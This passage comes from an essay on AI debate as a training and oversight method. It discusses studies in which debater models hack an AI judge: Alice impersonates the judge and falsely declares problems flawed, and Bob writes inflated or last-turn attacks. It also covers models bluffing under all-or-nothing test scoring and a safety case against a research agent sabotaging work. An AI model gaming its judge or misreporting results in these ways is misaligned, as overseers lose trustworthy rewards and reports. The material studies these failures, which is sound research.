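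Ordinary tests of language models already create a similar problem. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess always scores at least as well as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined used this scoring, while the tenth gave partial credit for admitting ignorance. They argue that all-or-nothing scoring leads developers to produce models that bluff. They also reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4, an older model, was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

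### Training against an AI judge

The Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* shows how quickly a model can learn to exploit its judge. Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The researchers knew the right answers but used them as a reward only in a comparison run.

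In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. In the debate version, Bob, the same model with different instructions, criticises the solution before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
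| Judge who sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge who also sees Bob's criticism | 74.7% | Held steady |
| Known answers, with no judge | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on known answers. That figure is rough, because the gap is under five points and the researchers trained on known answers only once. It matters more that accuracy stayed steady, because a developer without the right answers can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training there.

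In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. She also learned to declare problems flawed, although her instructions said that every problem had a solution. This is the risk that Irving and colleagues described, because Alice was pleading ignorance without having to win an argument about it. With Bob in the game, she declared problems flawed only occasionally.

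Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers had to limit Bob to between 50 and 150 words, which may also have kept him from explaining subtle errors. Even with the limit, he used capital letters and announced catastrophic flaws. Telling him to be an honest broker made no difference in the end, because his reward depended on Alice losing. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

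In another of their experiments, they rewarded Bob for correctly classifying Alice's solutions as right or wrong, and he learned to do it well. He improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict instead. A debater may therefore be able to recognise a surprising truth long before it can persuade the judge of it.

The team also tried allowing draws, and accuracy was no better than in the baseline, and sometimes worse. This result is weak evidence about questions that nobody can answer, because every problem in the study had an answer and a draw was never correct. Draws also create a bad incentive if each debater gets half a point, because a debater with a 20% chance of winning does better by making the question look unanswerable. A debater who claims that a question can't be settled should therefore lose if the judge rejects the claim.

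In 2026, another team trained Qwen3-30B to debate easier mathematics problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solutions became more accurate than they did without a critic, but the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the version with four statements, the critic learned to agree with a solution at first and then call it incorrect in the last statement, when nobody could reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. These results come from one run of each version, and the debater had almost mastered the problems before training.

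It is unclear how much the critic has to learn. In Google DeepMind's early runs, a critic that didn't train alongside Alice gave no improvement over the baseline. In a third 2026 experiment, which selected the best of several attempts instead of retraining the models, a fixed critic worked about as well as an improving one.

Training on even a few questions where the judge is predictable might also teach bad habits that spread to other questions. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest this is because the judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while each problem needs different mathematics.

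### Verdicts that can be reopened

Some decisions can't wait for the missing evidence. The judge can then give a provisional verdict, which someone reopens when the evidence arrives. This differs from scoring a delayed forecast, because people may already have acted on the verdict or used it in training. Without a record, an open question can easily become one of McMullin's abandoned disputes. The record should contain:

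- the question and both answers, in the words to which the debaters committed themselves
- the judge's probability for each answer and the evidence behind it
- the missing observations, and what both debaters say each possible result would mean
- a date for checking again and the name of the person who will do it
- every decision, later debate and training run that used the verdict

The last item is the easiest to neglect. If the verdict turns out to be wrong, developers can't simply remove its effect from a trained model. They may have to return to a copy saved before the mistake and train again with the corrected reward, so they need to know when the mistake entered training.

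The record should also allow for evidence that nobody expected. In the 1720s, James Bradley was looking for the yearly shift of the stars and found a different one, which arises because the Earth moves while starlight is travelling. This was good evidence that the Earth moves, but a judge who had agreed to reopen the question only for the expected shift would have waited more than a century longer, until Bessel measured it.

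Provisional verdicts are safe only if the mistakes made before they can be corrected are tolerable. Buhl and colleagues use a condition from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which is that the most harm a single decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, must be small compared with everything at stake. With 50 verdicts a day and evidence that takes 60 days to arrive, developers would act on 3,000 verdicts before they could correct the first. They shouldn't rely on provisional verdicts if a single one could cause a disaster.

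In Buhl and colleagues' plan, the system keeps training on rewards from debates while people use it. This can correct a debater that has started to behave differently, but it can't correct a false belief held by the judge, because that requires evidence from outside the debate.

### Which questions to allow

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe in a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Their argument has four parts:

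1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers to at most a small fraction of questions.
3. Continued training keeps that fraction small while people use the agent.
4. So few mistakes can't cause unacceptable harm.

The tasks include conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, such as how a program that operates a computer should store information for later use, but exclude questions that involve value judgements. Each task would take a person about 5 to 15 days, not counting the computing time for experiments. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, where it can run its own experiments, so it can produce some of the missing evidence instead of arguing about it.

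Under the plan, a debate returns no answer if small errors in the supporting claims could change the conclusion. This is safe, but it makes debate useless if it happens often. The company also uses a finished research paper only if it passes several separate debates. Suppose that a false paper has a 20% chance of passing each of ten debates. If the debates are independent, it passes all ten about once in ten million attempts. If the judges share the false belief that the paper supports, it could pass all ten nearly as easily as one. The rule also rejects some true papers. If the debates are independent, a true paper with a 95% chance of passing each one passes all ten only 60% of the time.

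Buhl and colleagues have to assume that systematic errors in human judgments are limited, and that an AI model that imitates human judges adds few of its own. They expect this to be among the hardest parts of their argument to support. Developers can compare human verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but success there may not carry over to other subjects, where developers can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues also concede that some truths may be hard to defend by step-by-step argument, especially those that researchers recognise from long experience. They don't think anyone could make a strong safety case of this kind with current techniques.

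Even when value judgements are excluded, an empirical question about AI research may have an answer that nearly every expert finds absurd, and the assumption about human input is then most likely to fail. Irving and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to know which questions people can't judge with confidence. Developers could look for these by running trial debates on questions that experiments have recently settled with surprising results, using judges who haven't heard the outcome. If the judges keep choosing the wrong side on one type of question, developers can leave that type out of training until they have a test for it.
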